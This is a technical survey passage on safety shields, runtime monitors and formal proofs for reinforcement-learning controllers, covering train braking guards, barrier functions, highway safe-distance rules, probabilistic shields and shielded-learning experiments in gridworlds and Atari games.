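A person can read the train's monitor directly off the controller, but this becomes error-prone in longer models. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives the monitor together with a proof that it is correct. The method starts from the statement that some run of the controller turns the old values of the variables into the new ones. It then replaces each piece of the program with logic until only arithmetic remains. A choice between branches becomes "or", a test becomes a condition joined by "and", and an assignment becomes an equation. The full monitor for the train also requires that the controller leave the position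 and speed unchanged, since a decision alone can't move the train.

ModelPlex does the slow reasoning before the machine runs. At runtime, the computer only inserts measured values into a formula, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. Because computers round decimal numbers, Mitsch and Platzer store each quantity as a lower and an upper bound and accept an action only if the condition holds for the whole interval, which makes the monitor slightly stricter. ModelPlex can also produce monitors that detect when the real machine behaves differently from the model.

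Mitsch and Platzer point out that by the time the safety condition fails, the accident has happened, so monitoring that condition is too late. Monitoring the invariant can also be too late, because once x + v²/(2B) exceeds e, even full braking can't stop the train in time. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the problem with a water tank whose controller sets the flow directly. If the level is x, the maximum is m and the longest cycle is T, the inflow may be at most (m − x)/T. With 0.4 liters of space left and a one-second cycle, the monitor rejects an inflow of 0.5 liters per second while the level is still within its limits.

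### Guards for any acceleration

Many machines can choose any acceleration within a range. A hybrid program expresses this as a := ∗, which assigns an arbitrary number, followed by a test that discards unsafe values. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give such a guard for a machine that approaches a fixed obstacle. If d is the measured distance to the obstacle, it amounts to

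d − ε > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B),

where a may lie anywhere between −B and A. The margin ε covers errors in the measured positions. A learning agent can then accelerate gently in places where the rule would forbid full acceleration.

This formula is correct only if the machine is still moving when the cycle ends. Suppose a car traveling at 2.5 m/s brakes at 5 m/s², its brakes can reach 8 m/s², and the cycle lasts one second. The car stops after half a second, having traveled 0.625 meters. The formula gives only 0.39 meters, because it treats the car as if it rolled backward for the second half of the cycle. If an obstacle were half a meter away, this action would pass the test and the car would hit the obstacle.

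In their highway model, Prebet and colleagues treat a car that would stop within the cycle as a separate case, and calculate its stopping position from the braking rate it has chosen. If the car would still be moving at the end of the cycle, they add the distance it covers during the cycle to its later braking distance. If the car is already braking harder than its guaranteed minimum, they assume only the minimum, because the brakes may not keep delivering more.

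They compare the result with the place where the car in front would stop if it braked as hard as possible. The two positions must be more than a car's length apart. As with the train, they wrote the specification, the motion model and the guard themselves.

### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often express the same idea with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the states the machine may occupy and negative elsewhere. The rule allows an action a only if

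ḣ + κh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action and κ is a positive number. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

For the train, a natural choice is the track left over after braking, h = e − x − v²/(2B). Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/B), so the rule becomes

v(1 + a/B) ≤ κh.

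Full braking makes the left side zero, so the train always has an allowed action while h is not negative. The rule puts an upper limit on the acceleration. If κ is 0.1 per second, B is 1 m/s² and the train moves at 20 m/s with 300 meters left, h is 100 and the train must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. A post-shield can reduce any higher acceleration to this limit, so the train brakes gradually instead of switching suddenly to full force.

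The expert has to supply the equations of motion, the function h and the number κ, and show that in every state where h is at least zero, some available action satisfies the inequality. Finding h is usually the hard part. Here h came from the same fallback as the train guard.

A smaller κ makes the rule more cautious. With κ at 0.1 per second, the train may accelerate at 0.5 m/s² only if at least 500 meters remain. With κ at 1 per second, 230 meters are enough, slightly less than the 230.4 meters the guard requires. The difference matters because the barrier condition has to hold at every instant, but the computer checks it only once per cycle. A train that accelerates for a full second from 230 meters overruns the limit by about 40 centimeters, even if it then brakes at full strength. An expert who uses a barrier function with a slow controller therefore needs to add a margin for the time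 between checks.

### A safe-distance rule for road traffic

Cars share the road with other drivers, so an expert writing constraints has to decide how badly to assume those drivers will behave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a boxed-in car can do nothing to prevent a collision, so a specification that forbids every accident is not realizable. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, instead requires a car never to cause an accident and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It formalizes an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care.

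For two cars in the same lane, the rule sets a minimum gap. With the symbols changed to match the train guard, the formula in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) is

d = v₁ρ + Aρ²/2 + (v₁ + Aρ)²/(2B) − v₂²/(2C).

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to A during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at a rate of at least B. The front car brakes at a rate of at most C. The first three terms are the same as in the train guard, with ρ in place of T, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

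In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) write this rule as a nondeterministic controller. If the gap is at least d, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. If it is smaller, the rear car must brake at B or more, while the front car may still act freely within its braking limit. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both must brake, and the required gap is the sum of their stopping distances after each has accelerated for the full reaction time.

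The expert supplies the reaction time, the strongest acceleration and the two braking rates, which greatly affect the required gap. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, ρ is 1 s, A is 2 m/s², B is 4 m/s² and C is 8 m/s². The rear car may need 81.5 meters to stop and the front car 25, so the gap must be at least 56.5 meters, nearly three seconds of driving. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² as well, the required gap falls to about 26 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want carmakers to settle such values with regulators. They warn that overly defensive cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

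The rule is also stricter than a separate guard on each acceleration, because it assumes the rear car will use its maximum acceleration. In the first example, Strauss and Mitsch's model requires a car 50 meters behind the leader to brake, even though the car could coast for a second and still stop in time. Coasting requires a gap of only 45 meters.

### How the fallback can make a rule too cautious

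The fallback expert limits which actions the rule can allow. If the expert assumes weaker brakes or a longer control cycle than the machine has, the rule blocks some safe actions. The table shows how much track must remain for the train to be allowed to accelerate from 20 m/s at 0.5 m/s².

| Assumed braking rate | Longest control cycle | Track that must remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.1 s | 203.0 m |
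| 1 m/s² | 1 s | 230.4 m |
| 1 m/s² | 5 s | 359.4 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1 s | 440.5 m |

A faster computer shortens the stopping distance by at most about 30 meters compared with the one-second cycle, while halving the assumed braking rate adds 210 meters. But the expert can't just assume the brakes' best performance, because the rule becomes unsafe if wet rails lower the real braking rate. Feng and colleagues address this with adaptive shields, which start from cautious bounds and relax them as the train measures its response.

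A fallback formula can also be too strict because of how the author writes it. In Fulton and Platzer's cruise control, the fallback is to widen the gap. If r is the gap and w is the speed at which it is growing, the follower may close in only if

r + wT − BT²/2 ≥ (w − BT)²/(2A).

Here, A is the relative acceleration that widens the gap, and B is the one that closes it. Suppose a faster car merges 5 meters ahead and pulls away at 10 m/s, with A = 5 m/s², B = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s. The left side is 6 meters and the right side is 9.6, so the follower has to keep widening a gap that is already growing. This happens because the square on the right gives the same value whether the cars are moving apart or together. Dropping the requirement whenever the gap would still be growing at the end of the cycle could fix this.

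The choice of fallback also affects which states a rule accepts. Braking is the right fallback for a train, which can't leave its track, but a car can also steer. A car traveling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 56 meters to stop. If it can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², it moves 3 meters to the side within about 37 meters of road, not counting the distance it needs to straighten out. A rule with braking as its only fallback therefore treats a stationary obstacle 45 meters ahead as unavoidable, even if the next lane is empty. Prebet and colleagues use two fallbacks in their single-lane model. The car brakes if the other car is in front and accelerates if it is behind. An expert could write a rule that accepts any state from which braking or swerving would still prevent a collision, but would then have to model the next lane and every car that might enter it.

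## Proofs: how a constraint is verified and what the proof guarantees

Before anyone relies on a rule such as the train guard, its author has to establish four things:

1. Every action that the rule allows keeps the system in the safe set.
2. The rule always allows at least one action.
3. The environment model includes everything that the real environment can do.
4. The program on the machine applies the same rule that the author verified.

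A proof can show whether the allowed actions are safe and whether at least one always exists, because both questions concern only the rule and the model. The proof assumes that the model is correct, so it can't verify that. Hunt and colleagues explicitly assume that the equations of motion accurately describe the environment. Runtime monitors, such as those used in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), can detect a departure from the model only after it has begun.

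ModelPlex proves that the runtime formula agrees with the controller, and a tool called VeriPhy extends the proof to the executable program, including its arithmetic. Prebet and colleagues ran their highway monitor as Python code without VeriPhy's guarantees, so their results depend on their having programmed the formula correctly.

### The train proof

The train from the previous section may accelerate only if it could still stop before the point e after a full control cycle. The proof that it never passes e uses the invariant

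x + v²/(2B) ≤ e,

together with the assumption that A, B and T are positive. The left side is the place where the train would stop if it braked at once. Call it S.

The invariant holds at the start because the model's initial condition includes it. The invariant also implies safety, because v²/(2B) can't be negative, so x is at most S, and S is at most e.

The remaining step is to show that one control cycle preserves the invariant, whichever branch the controller takes. While the train moves with acceleration a, its position changes at rate v and its speed at rate a. The stopping point therefore changes at rate

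S′ = v + va/B = v(1 + a/B).

If the train brakes, a is −B and S′ is zero, so the stopping point doesn't move and remains at or before e throughout the cycle.

If the train accelerates, a is A and S′ is zero or positive. The stopping point moves forward and is farthest along the track at the end of the longest possible cycle, when

S = x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

The controller accelerates only if this quantity, the left side of the guard, is at most e, so S can't pass e during the cycle.

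Each cycle therefore starts and ends with the invariant true, so by induction the train never passes e, however many cycles it runs. For example, suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s with 240 meters left, and A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s. It could brake to a stop in 200 meters. Accelerating for one second and then braking would take 230.4 meters, so the guard permits it to accelerate. After that second, 219.75 meters remain. Accelerating for another second before braking would take 241.25 meters, so the train has to brake, and it stops 9.6 meters before e.

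The controller also always has an allowed action, because braking has no guard. The author has to check this separately, since the safety formula can be true even of a controller that allows no action. The formula covers every run of the program, and a failed test ends a run. If every test failed, the program would have no runs beyond the starting state that could violate the formula.

A similar proof works when the exact braking strength is unknown. In one model from Feng and colleagues, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. Together they guarantee a braking rate of at least θₘᵢₙB − φₘₐₓ, which replaces B in the invariant. With B at 1 m/s², θ at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 0.7 m/s², and a train at 20 m/s needs 286 meters to stop. If measurements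 tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.9 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 222 meters.

For this, Feng and colleagues also require that tighter bounds never turn a state that satisfies the invariant into one that doesn't. This condition holds because tighter bounds can only raise the guaranteed braking rate. The guarantee is probabilistic because the bounds come from noisy measurements.

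### What the theorem prover checks

Besides the specification, the model and the rule, the expert must give KeYmaera X a proof. For the train, the main creative step is finding the invariant. KeYmaera X then checks that every step follows from the rules of the logic and that the remaining statements about real numbers are true. For the highway car of Prebet and colleagues, the proof that the car never hits the one in front took 21,068 elementary steps. KeYmaera X checked them in about 15 seconds, more than half of which went to arithmetic.

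This catches mistakes in the reasoning, such as the faulty guard that compares the remaining track only with the current braking distance. The proof fails for that guard because it would have to show that a train able to stop now can still stop after another cycle of acceleration, which is false.

A proof can fail even when the rule is safe. If the expert had chosen x ≤ e as the invariant, the proof would fail even with the correct guard. A train one meter before e at 20 m/s satisfies x ≤ e, but it will pass e however hard it brakes. The guard never lets the train reach that state, but the invariant x ≤ e does not exclude it. When a proof fails, the expert has to work out whether to repair the rule or the invariant.

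### Checking every state of a finite model

If the world is finite, a program can check a hand-written rule by trying everything the rule allows, without needing an invariant. Starting from the initial states, it applies every allowed action in each state it reaches and follows every outcome in the model, until it finds no new states. The check fails if the program reaches a state that violates the specification or one in which the rule allows no action. It then returns the path to that state, called a counterexample.

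Suppose the person writing the water-tank rule misreads the specification as allowing a level of exactly 100 liters. Three seconds of inflow add at most 6 liters, so they let the valve open at 94 liters or below instead of 93. The check returns a path that ends with the valve opening at 94 liters and the level rising to 96, 98 and 100. The last state violates the specification, and the path shows which guard allowed it.

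Random testing could easily miss this fault, because it appears only if the agent opens the valve at exactly 94 liters, the inflow then runs at its maximum for three seconds, and nobody draws any water. The exhaustive check is certain to find it, and is quick. The model has 594 combinations of a safe level and a valve condition, with at most five outcomes each, so the check examines fewer than 3,000 transitions.

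The same search also finds rules so strict that they leave the drone with no allowed action. Suppose a rule forbids any move that might end in the column of cells directly beside the building. From 1A, the wind may carry the drone to 2B and then to 3C. At 3C, north may end in 4D and east may end in 4C or 4D, so this rule forbids both of the drone's remaining actions, while the correct rule allows it to fly north.

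In published work on finite worlds, researchers usually compute the rule by search instead of checking one that a person wrote. Könighofer and colleagues note that the backward search for dangerous states takes time proportional to the size of the model, and that current methods handle environments with billions of states. A forward check of a finished rule also visits each transition at most once. Its result depends on the chosen starting states, so the rule's author must include every state in which someone might switch the machine on.

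### Proving that a safe action always exists

When sensor readings and actions are real numbers, a program can't list every situation in which a rule might leave the agent without an allowed action. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) instead use a logical solver to check, before deployment, whether the rules always leave the agent an allowed action. They wrote the safety rules and the description of the robot's movement by hand. At runtime, software replaces any action that breaks the rules.

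Kim and colleagues' main test is a simulated robot that has to reach a target among unknown obstacles. The robot takes 23 laser distance readings, and at each step it turns and then moves forward or backward. One rule forbids a right turn if any reading is at or below a threshold, which they calculated from the robot's movement and its largest turn. Another limits each forward move to the free distance ahead.

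With only these rules, the robot tended to swing back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out, so Kim and colleagues added a rule against loops. The shield stores recent moves, sorts positions and actions into coarse cells, and forbids the robot from repeating an action in the same place. The rule makes it harder to guarantee that an action is always available, because even standing still counts as a repetition.

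Let φ(a, o, h) mean that action a obeys all the rules when the robot observes o and the shield's memory holds h. The realizability check asks whether

for every o and h, there is an a such that φ(a, o, h).

The solver treats the observation and the memory as an opponent's move and the action as the reply.

Such a check may never finish if the rules can refer without limit to earlier values of a variable. Kim and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the formulas. A formula stating that the robot's position equals its previous position plus its previous move becomes one stating that if the current position plus the current move lies in a region, the robot will be in that region at the next step. They prove that this works when the current values fully determine the next values that matter to the rules. The check is then certain to finish with an answer.

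The check was compared with ordinary testing, which ran each of nine versions of the loop rule for 500 episodes and counted the episodes in which the shield found no allowed action.

| Moves remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The version with 100 remembered moves and 30 action cells never failed in 500 test episodes, but the solver showed that it can fail. A plausible reason is that 100 remembered moves are enough to rule out all 30 kinds of action in one place. The test result is weak evidence of safety because, at the 95 percent confidence level, the failure rate could still be as high as about one episode in 170.

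For the remaining experiments, Kim and colleagues used a version that had passed the check. Without a shield, one fully trained agent reached its target in 87 percent of runs and collided in 3 percent. The collision rules eliminated the collisions and left the success rate unchanged. Adding the loop rule raised it to 90 percent, and choosing the safe turn closest to the agent's own raised it to 92 percent. In a second environment, where four agents cross a shared space and the shield has access to all their positions, collision rates of 35 to 49 percent fell to zero.

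Kim and colleagues also tested an agent that had no access to the laser readings, and it collided in 78 percent of runs. The collision rules alone reduced this to zero, but about 1 percent of runs with the loop rule ended in a collision. The researchers attribute these collisions to obstacles that the sensors did not detect, and say that more laser beams would prevent such collisions. The realizability proof was still correct, because it shows only that some action obeys the rules for any set of readings. The rules can only protect the robot from obstacles that appear in the readings.

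The check can also reject a rule that would always work in practice, because it covers every combination of readings and memory, including some that a shielded robot could never encounter.

### A proved model and two neural networks that failed

An expert can also use a proved rule to check a trained agent before deployment. If the agent's own choices always obey the rule, the agent needs no shield. Prebet and colleagues tried this with neural networks that drive a simulated highway car by choosing to brake, hold speed or accelerate.

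They first proved their hand-written model in KeYmaera X. The proof covers trips of any length and lets the reaction time and braking force vary within limits. For the case in which the car drives behind another, they then reduced the question about the network to one formula:

invariant(state) → monitor(state, the network's action).

If this condition holds for every possible input, the network can never cause a crash in the model. A verification program called NCubeV searches for inputs that violate the condition and groups them into regions.

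The first network failed verification. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found 14,917 regions in which the network's choice breaks the rule. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes with the simulator's usual front-car driver and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Prebet and colleagues explain that the front car rarely braked hard during training, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

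They trained a second, smaller network in harder traffic, where a car had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. The network never crashed in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. NCubeV nevertheless found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations based on them produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car, so the 1,000 successful runs were far from proof that the network was safe. The number of regions depends on how NCubeV divides the inputs, so it doesn't measure how often the network would fail on the road.

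The proved rule could still keep the first network from crashing. The network alone crashed behind a braking car in 996 of 1,000 runs that started in states satisfying the invariant. It never crashed when a monitor replaced unsafe choices with the fallback, or when a shield restricted it to its most probable safe action. Its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5 in both cases.

The simulator had to be adjusted to match the model. Under its original settings, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed, so a car traveling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would lower its target to 15 m/s and still speed up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained their networks under a setting that controls acceleration directly. Later, some simulated cars crashed even though they braked as the proof required. The simulator was calculating motion in coarse time steps, and these crashes disappeared with finer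 ones.

A network that fails verification for some inputs may still be provably safe for others. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore divides the input space into regions, estimates by sampling which ones are safe, and then formally verifies those. A single counterexample is enough to reclassify a region as unsafe. The shield then has to act only in regions that were not proved safe.

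### Theorems about shielded learning

The train proof covers one rule for one machine, but Alshiekh and colleagues prove three general results about shields that a program computes from a specification and a finite model. Their arguments also show what to expect from a hand-built rule.

By the correctness theorem, no agent can violate the specification while the shield is active, and the shield always leaves an action available, provided that the model covers the real environment and the system starts in the safe set. The proof is an induction like the one for the train. By definition, every state in the safe set has an action that keeps the system in the set whatever the environment does within the model, and the shield allows only such actions. A violation can therefore occur only after the environment does something that the model excludes. The same argument works for a hand-built rule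 if the states that satisfy the invariant replace the safe set and each of them has an allowed action.

Correctness alone is a weak requirement. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, points out that anyone who has one correct agent can build a correct shield by allowing only what that agent would do. For example, a shield that makes the train brake at every step is correct in this sense. A shield that allows everything never interferes, but it is generally not correct.

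The theorem on minimal interference shows that the computed shield blocks an action only when it must. If the shield blocks an action, the environment in the model could respond to that action by forcing a violation within a finite number of steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that fits the same model and everything observed so far, and in which every outcome the model permits has a positive probability. If the agent took the blocked action there, it would face a nonzero risk of violating the specification whatever it did afterward. Because the observations so far fit both environments, the shield has to block the action.

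The result applies only to the model, so a blocked action may be harmless in the real environment, for example because the inflow to the water tank never reaches 2 liters a second. A hand-built rule achieves minimal interference only if its invariant describes the whole safe set, as the invariants for the tank and the drone do.

The theorem that learning converges under a shield requires that the shield stay fixed throughout and that the learner see the shield's internal state, unless the current observation already determines it. The proof pairs each environment state with each shield state. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process in which some states offer fewer actions, so any algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes also converges with the shield.

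A post-shield must also use fixed probabilities to choose a substitute when the agent proposes only unsafe actions. Otherwise, the same proposal in the same state could have different effects early and late in training, and the combined system would no longer be a Markov decision process.

The theorem guarantees convergence only to the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy if the rule is too strict. It also applies only to learning algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee. Simple Q-learning, which stores a value for every state and action, has one under standard conditions, but deep Q-learning in general does not. The argument also does not apply directly to the adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues while the shields' bounds are still changing.

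### Why probability changes the picture

All these results concern specifications that the agent must never violate. Checking each step separately is enough for these specifications, because if no step adds risk, the total risk is zero. If a specification tolerates some risk, many individually acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable total risk.

In the earlier example with a risk budget of 0.1, a shield that counts only future risk resets the budget each time the agent survives, so it keeps allowing an action that uses the whole budget by itself.

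Könighofer and colleagues consider two alternatives. A shield could record that the agent has taken the risky action and forbid it from then on. This meets the specification, but such a shield tends to be cautious and hard to compute, and it restricts the agent because of dangers that have already passed. A shield could also forbid the risky action altogether. That works here because a safe action is always available, but in other environments it could block every action even though safe behavior is possible. Könighofer and colleagues prefer the shield that accounts only for future risk, and accept that it may exceed the budget.

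### No shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Better memory does not solve the problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, May 2026) proves that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive, the two properties that Alshiekh and colleagues established for zero risk. A safe shield keeps every agent's total risk within the limit. A maximally permissive shield never interferes with an agent whose total risk is already within the limit.

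The proof needs an environment with only five states. A fair coin toss sends the agent into room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe door and a bad door that leads to disaster, and the specification tolerates a 50 percent risk of disaster. An agent that takes the bad door in either one of the rooms, but not both, has a 50 percent chance of disaster and so meets the specification. An agent that takes the bad door in both rooms is certain to meet disaster.

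Suppose the agent is in room 1 and chooses the bad door. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2.

- If the shield blocks the choice, it interferes with the agent that is reckless only in room 1, so it is not maximally permissive.
- If the shield allows the choice, it must block the bad door in room 2, or the agent that is reckless in both rooms would get through. It then interferes with the agent that is reckless only in room 2, so again it is not maximally permissive.

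The same construction works for other risk limits ν. If ν is below one half, the bad doors can lead to disaster with probability 2ν, so taking the bad door in just one room produces exactly the permitted risk. If ν is above one half, the original doors work unchanged. Giving the shield memory doesn't help, because it would need information about how the agent would have behaved in a room it never entered.

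Heck and colleagues propose shields with weaker guarantees. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else, and a pessimistic shield assumes the opposite. A saturated shield is safe, but permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. The table shows how each treats the two rooms.

| Shield | Bad door in room 1 | Bad door in room 2 | Highest possible risk |
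|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | 100% |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0% |
| Saturated (one version) | Allowed | Blocked | 50% |

The optimistic shield never interferes with an agent that meets the specification, but in this example it allows the worst agent to go directly to an unsafe state. The pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit, but in the experiments of Heck and colleagues it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk.

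They prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they start with a strict shield and add permissions from recorded behavior, checking after each addition that the worst permitted agent stays within the limit. An online version learns from each episode but adds permissions only between episodes. If it added them immediately, it would allow the bad door in whichever room the agent landed in, room 1 or room 2. Each permission would pass the check on its own, but with both in place the reckless agent would meet disaster every time.

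A person who writes a rule for a specification that tolerates some risk faces the same choice. To keep every agent within the risk limit, they must decide in advance where agents may take risks. The rule will then block some agents that would have stayed within the limit by taking risks elsewhere.

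## Experiments in gridworlds and games

Researchers have trained agents with and without shields in grid worlds and video games to find out how shields affect learning. In these settings, a crash does no harm and a person can often describe the world exactly. A proof that a shield is correct doesn't show its effect on learning, and the convergence theorem doesn't estimate how long learning takes or cover deep Q-learning.

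### The founding experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues published the first such comparisons in 2018. They wrote the specifications and environment models by hand and used a program to compute the shields. They plot each agent's reward per episode but don't state how many training runs the graphs represent, so small differences between the curves could be due to chance.

In one experiment, a robot in a 9-by-9 grid has to visit several colored regions in a fixed order. It must not hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The robot receives a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a rule. It learns by simple Q-learning.

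Alshiekh and colleagues compared three versions of the robot. Two had no shield, and one of these received a large penalty for unsafe actions. The third had a post-shield and received a penalty whenever the shield blocked its chosen action. Only the unshielded robots had episodes with negative rewards. The robot with the large penalty was also the only one that never reached the maximum reward. In this grid, raising the penalty made the robot worse at its task and didn't prevent accidents during training.

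Alshiekh and colleagues used a 15-by-9 grid to test whether it helps to let a robot rank several actions. The robot has to visit two regions in order without hitting a wall or the opponent that circles the grid's center. With ranking, the robot submits a ranked list of three actions instead of a single action, and the shield carries out the first safe one. The shield picks a substitute itself only if all three are unsafe.

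Ranking lets the robot learn more from each refusal, because it can update its estimate for every refused action as well as for the action the shield performed. A refusal gives two updates if the robot proposes one action and up to four if it proposes three, which is enough to cover all four directions the robot can move in.

Only the robot that ranked three actions and was not penalized for refused actions found the optimal path. Robots that proposed one action at a time, or that were penalized, settled on worse paths. Neither ranking actions nor removing the penalty changes which safe path is best, as long as the robot can observe where the opponent is, so the other robots had probably explored too little. But when Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor, penalizing each intervention improved training.

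For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues simulated a heater whose energy use has several local minima, so an agent may settle for a water level that is better only than nearby ones. They trained agents with Q-learning and with SARSA, a similar method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next. With either method, agents reached an optimal policy with or without the shield, but they did so much sooner with it. One likely reason is that the shield leaves the agent less to explore. In four of the six valve conditions, the valve is locked and only one choice remains.

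In the Atari game Seaquest, a deep Q-learning agent learns from screen images to steer a submarine that picks up divers and avoids or destroys other objects. The hand-written specification requires the submarine to surface before its oxygen runs out, and forbids it to surface while it has enough oxygen but no divers on board. The shielded agent never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield.

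The two rules don't protect the submarine from the objects around it, which may be why they had so little effect on the score. Alshiekh and colleagues also gave the shield better information than the agent had, by computing the shield's inputs directly from the state of the game simulator. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a shield could work from the screen images alone.

### Two drone grids and the price of zero risk

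In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, Könighofer and colleagues made similar comparisons with a newer learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which trains a neural network in small updates. They used a version that accepts an action mask, so the shield could act as a pre-shield. They wrote the specifications and grid models and used a program called Tempest to compute the shields. They averaged the results for each grid over five runs.

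In one grid, a drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building or a second drone. The model treats the second drone as an opponent that tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however that drone flies. The agent receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step.

The shielded agent never collided during or after training, and it learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions too and earned about as much reward. Könighofer and colleagues explain that avoiding the second drone is the hard part of this task. The shield prevents those collisions, so the agent only has to learn the way to the target.

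The other grid has wind instead of a second drone. In each cell, the wind has a set direction and a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone that way. The shield applies the probabilistic rule described earlier, with a horizon of 20 steps. Könighofer and colleagues tried risk limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, a narrow path close to the buildings where a crash is relatively likely. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them. With a limit of 0, it flew all the way around. Lower limits led to fewer crashes, as expected. But the agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and received more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a limit of 0.

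The strictest limit lowered the reward because, like the worst-case rule for the drone beside a building, it takes no account of how unlikely a crash is. It rules out even positions where the drone crashes only if the wind displaces it on each of its next two moves. The chance of that is 1 in 400, which the looser limits permit. If the passage between the buildings is too narrow to avoid such positions, the drone has to take the detour, which has more steps, and each step lowers the reward.

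A strict shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent learn its task and generalize, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy. Adding a large safety margin to a hand-built rule carries the same risk.

### A slippery cliff and a patrolling adversary

In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer published two more comparisons using MiniGridSafe, an extension of the grid-world library MiniGrid. MiniGridSafe adds slippery tiles and moving characters, and it automatically translates each grid into a formal model. The user writes only the safety property and the risk limit, and Tempest computes the shield. Pranger and Könighofer used the same learning algorithm as in the drone grids and averaged five runs for each setting.

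In the slippery cliff environment, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. On a slippery tile, it has a 10 percent chance of sliding north or south, depending on which way the tile tilts. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into lava. Pranger and Könighofer tested limits of 0.01 and 0.001 on the probability of ever falling into the lava, so the shield's risk calculation covers all future steps rather than just the next 20.

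With either limit, the agent earned a high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Average reward can be high despite many accidents. For example, an agent that reaches the goal in 95 percent of episodes and falls into the lava in the other 5 percent averages 0.9 points, close to the maximum of 1.

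In the other world, the agent has to reach a goal while an adversary patrols a fixed route. In the shield's model, the adversary does whatever is worst for the agent, and the risk limit is 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent didn't learn to avoid the adversary. It kept getting caught, and its reward stayed low.

The strictest limit did no visible damage in the adversary world, whereas a limit of 0 forced a long detour in the windy grid. The unshielded agent did much worse than the unshielded agent that faced a hostile drone, which eventually learned to avoid the drone. Both shielded agents learned quickly. These results come from closely connected groups, since Bettina Könighofer is an author of the 2018, 2025 and 2026 papers, and the two later papers use the same shield software.

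### Atari properties and shields that look a few steps ahead

Writing an environment model for most Atari games is impractical because the rules are hard to extract from the game's program. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) used the game emulator as the model instead. They wrote 43 safety properties by hand for about 30 games. Software detects violations from the number of lives left, the score, or the color and position of pixels.

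The properties vary widely in difficulty, and Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice of properties "highly subjective". One requires a bowler to score a strike with every throw. Another requires the player of the shooting game Assault to avoid overheating the gun, because the player loses a life when it overheats. They call a property shallow if the player could always have prevented a violation by acting differently at most 10 frames earlier. The overheating property is shallow because the player can always stop firing.

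The researchers first checked seven sets of trained agents without a shield. The agents came from five well-known learning algorithms, some in more than one implementation. For each property, every agent played from 30 starting states, which they created by waiting for different lengths of time before handing over control. The games and agents are otherwise deterministic, so these 30 playthroughs cover every possible outcome in this setup.

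The property held in all 30 playthroughs for only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property. All seven agents broke 24 of the 43 properties, including the one about overheating, and only 4 held for all seven. In most combinations, the agent kept the property in nearly every playthrough or almost none. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but even the safest fell short of 50 percent.

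Before each action, the shield simulates the game a fixed number of steps ahead, starting with the agent's preferred choice. If this leads to a violation, the shield tries other action sequences and picks the agent's most preferred action that begins a safe one. If it finds no safe sequence, it allows the agent's original choice. A person wrote only the specification, because the emulator supplies the model and the search decides which actions to allow.

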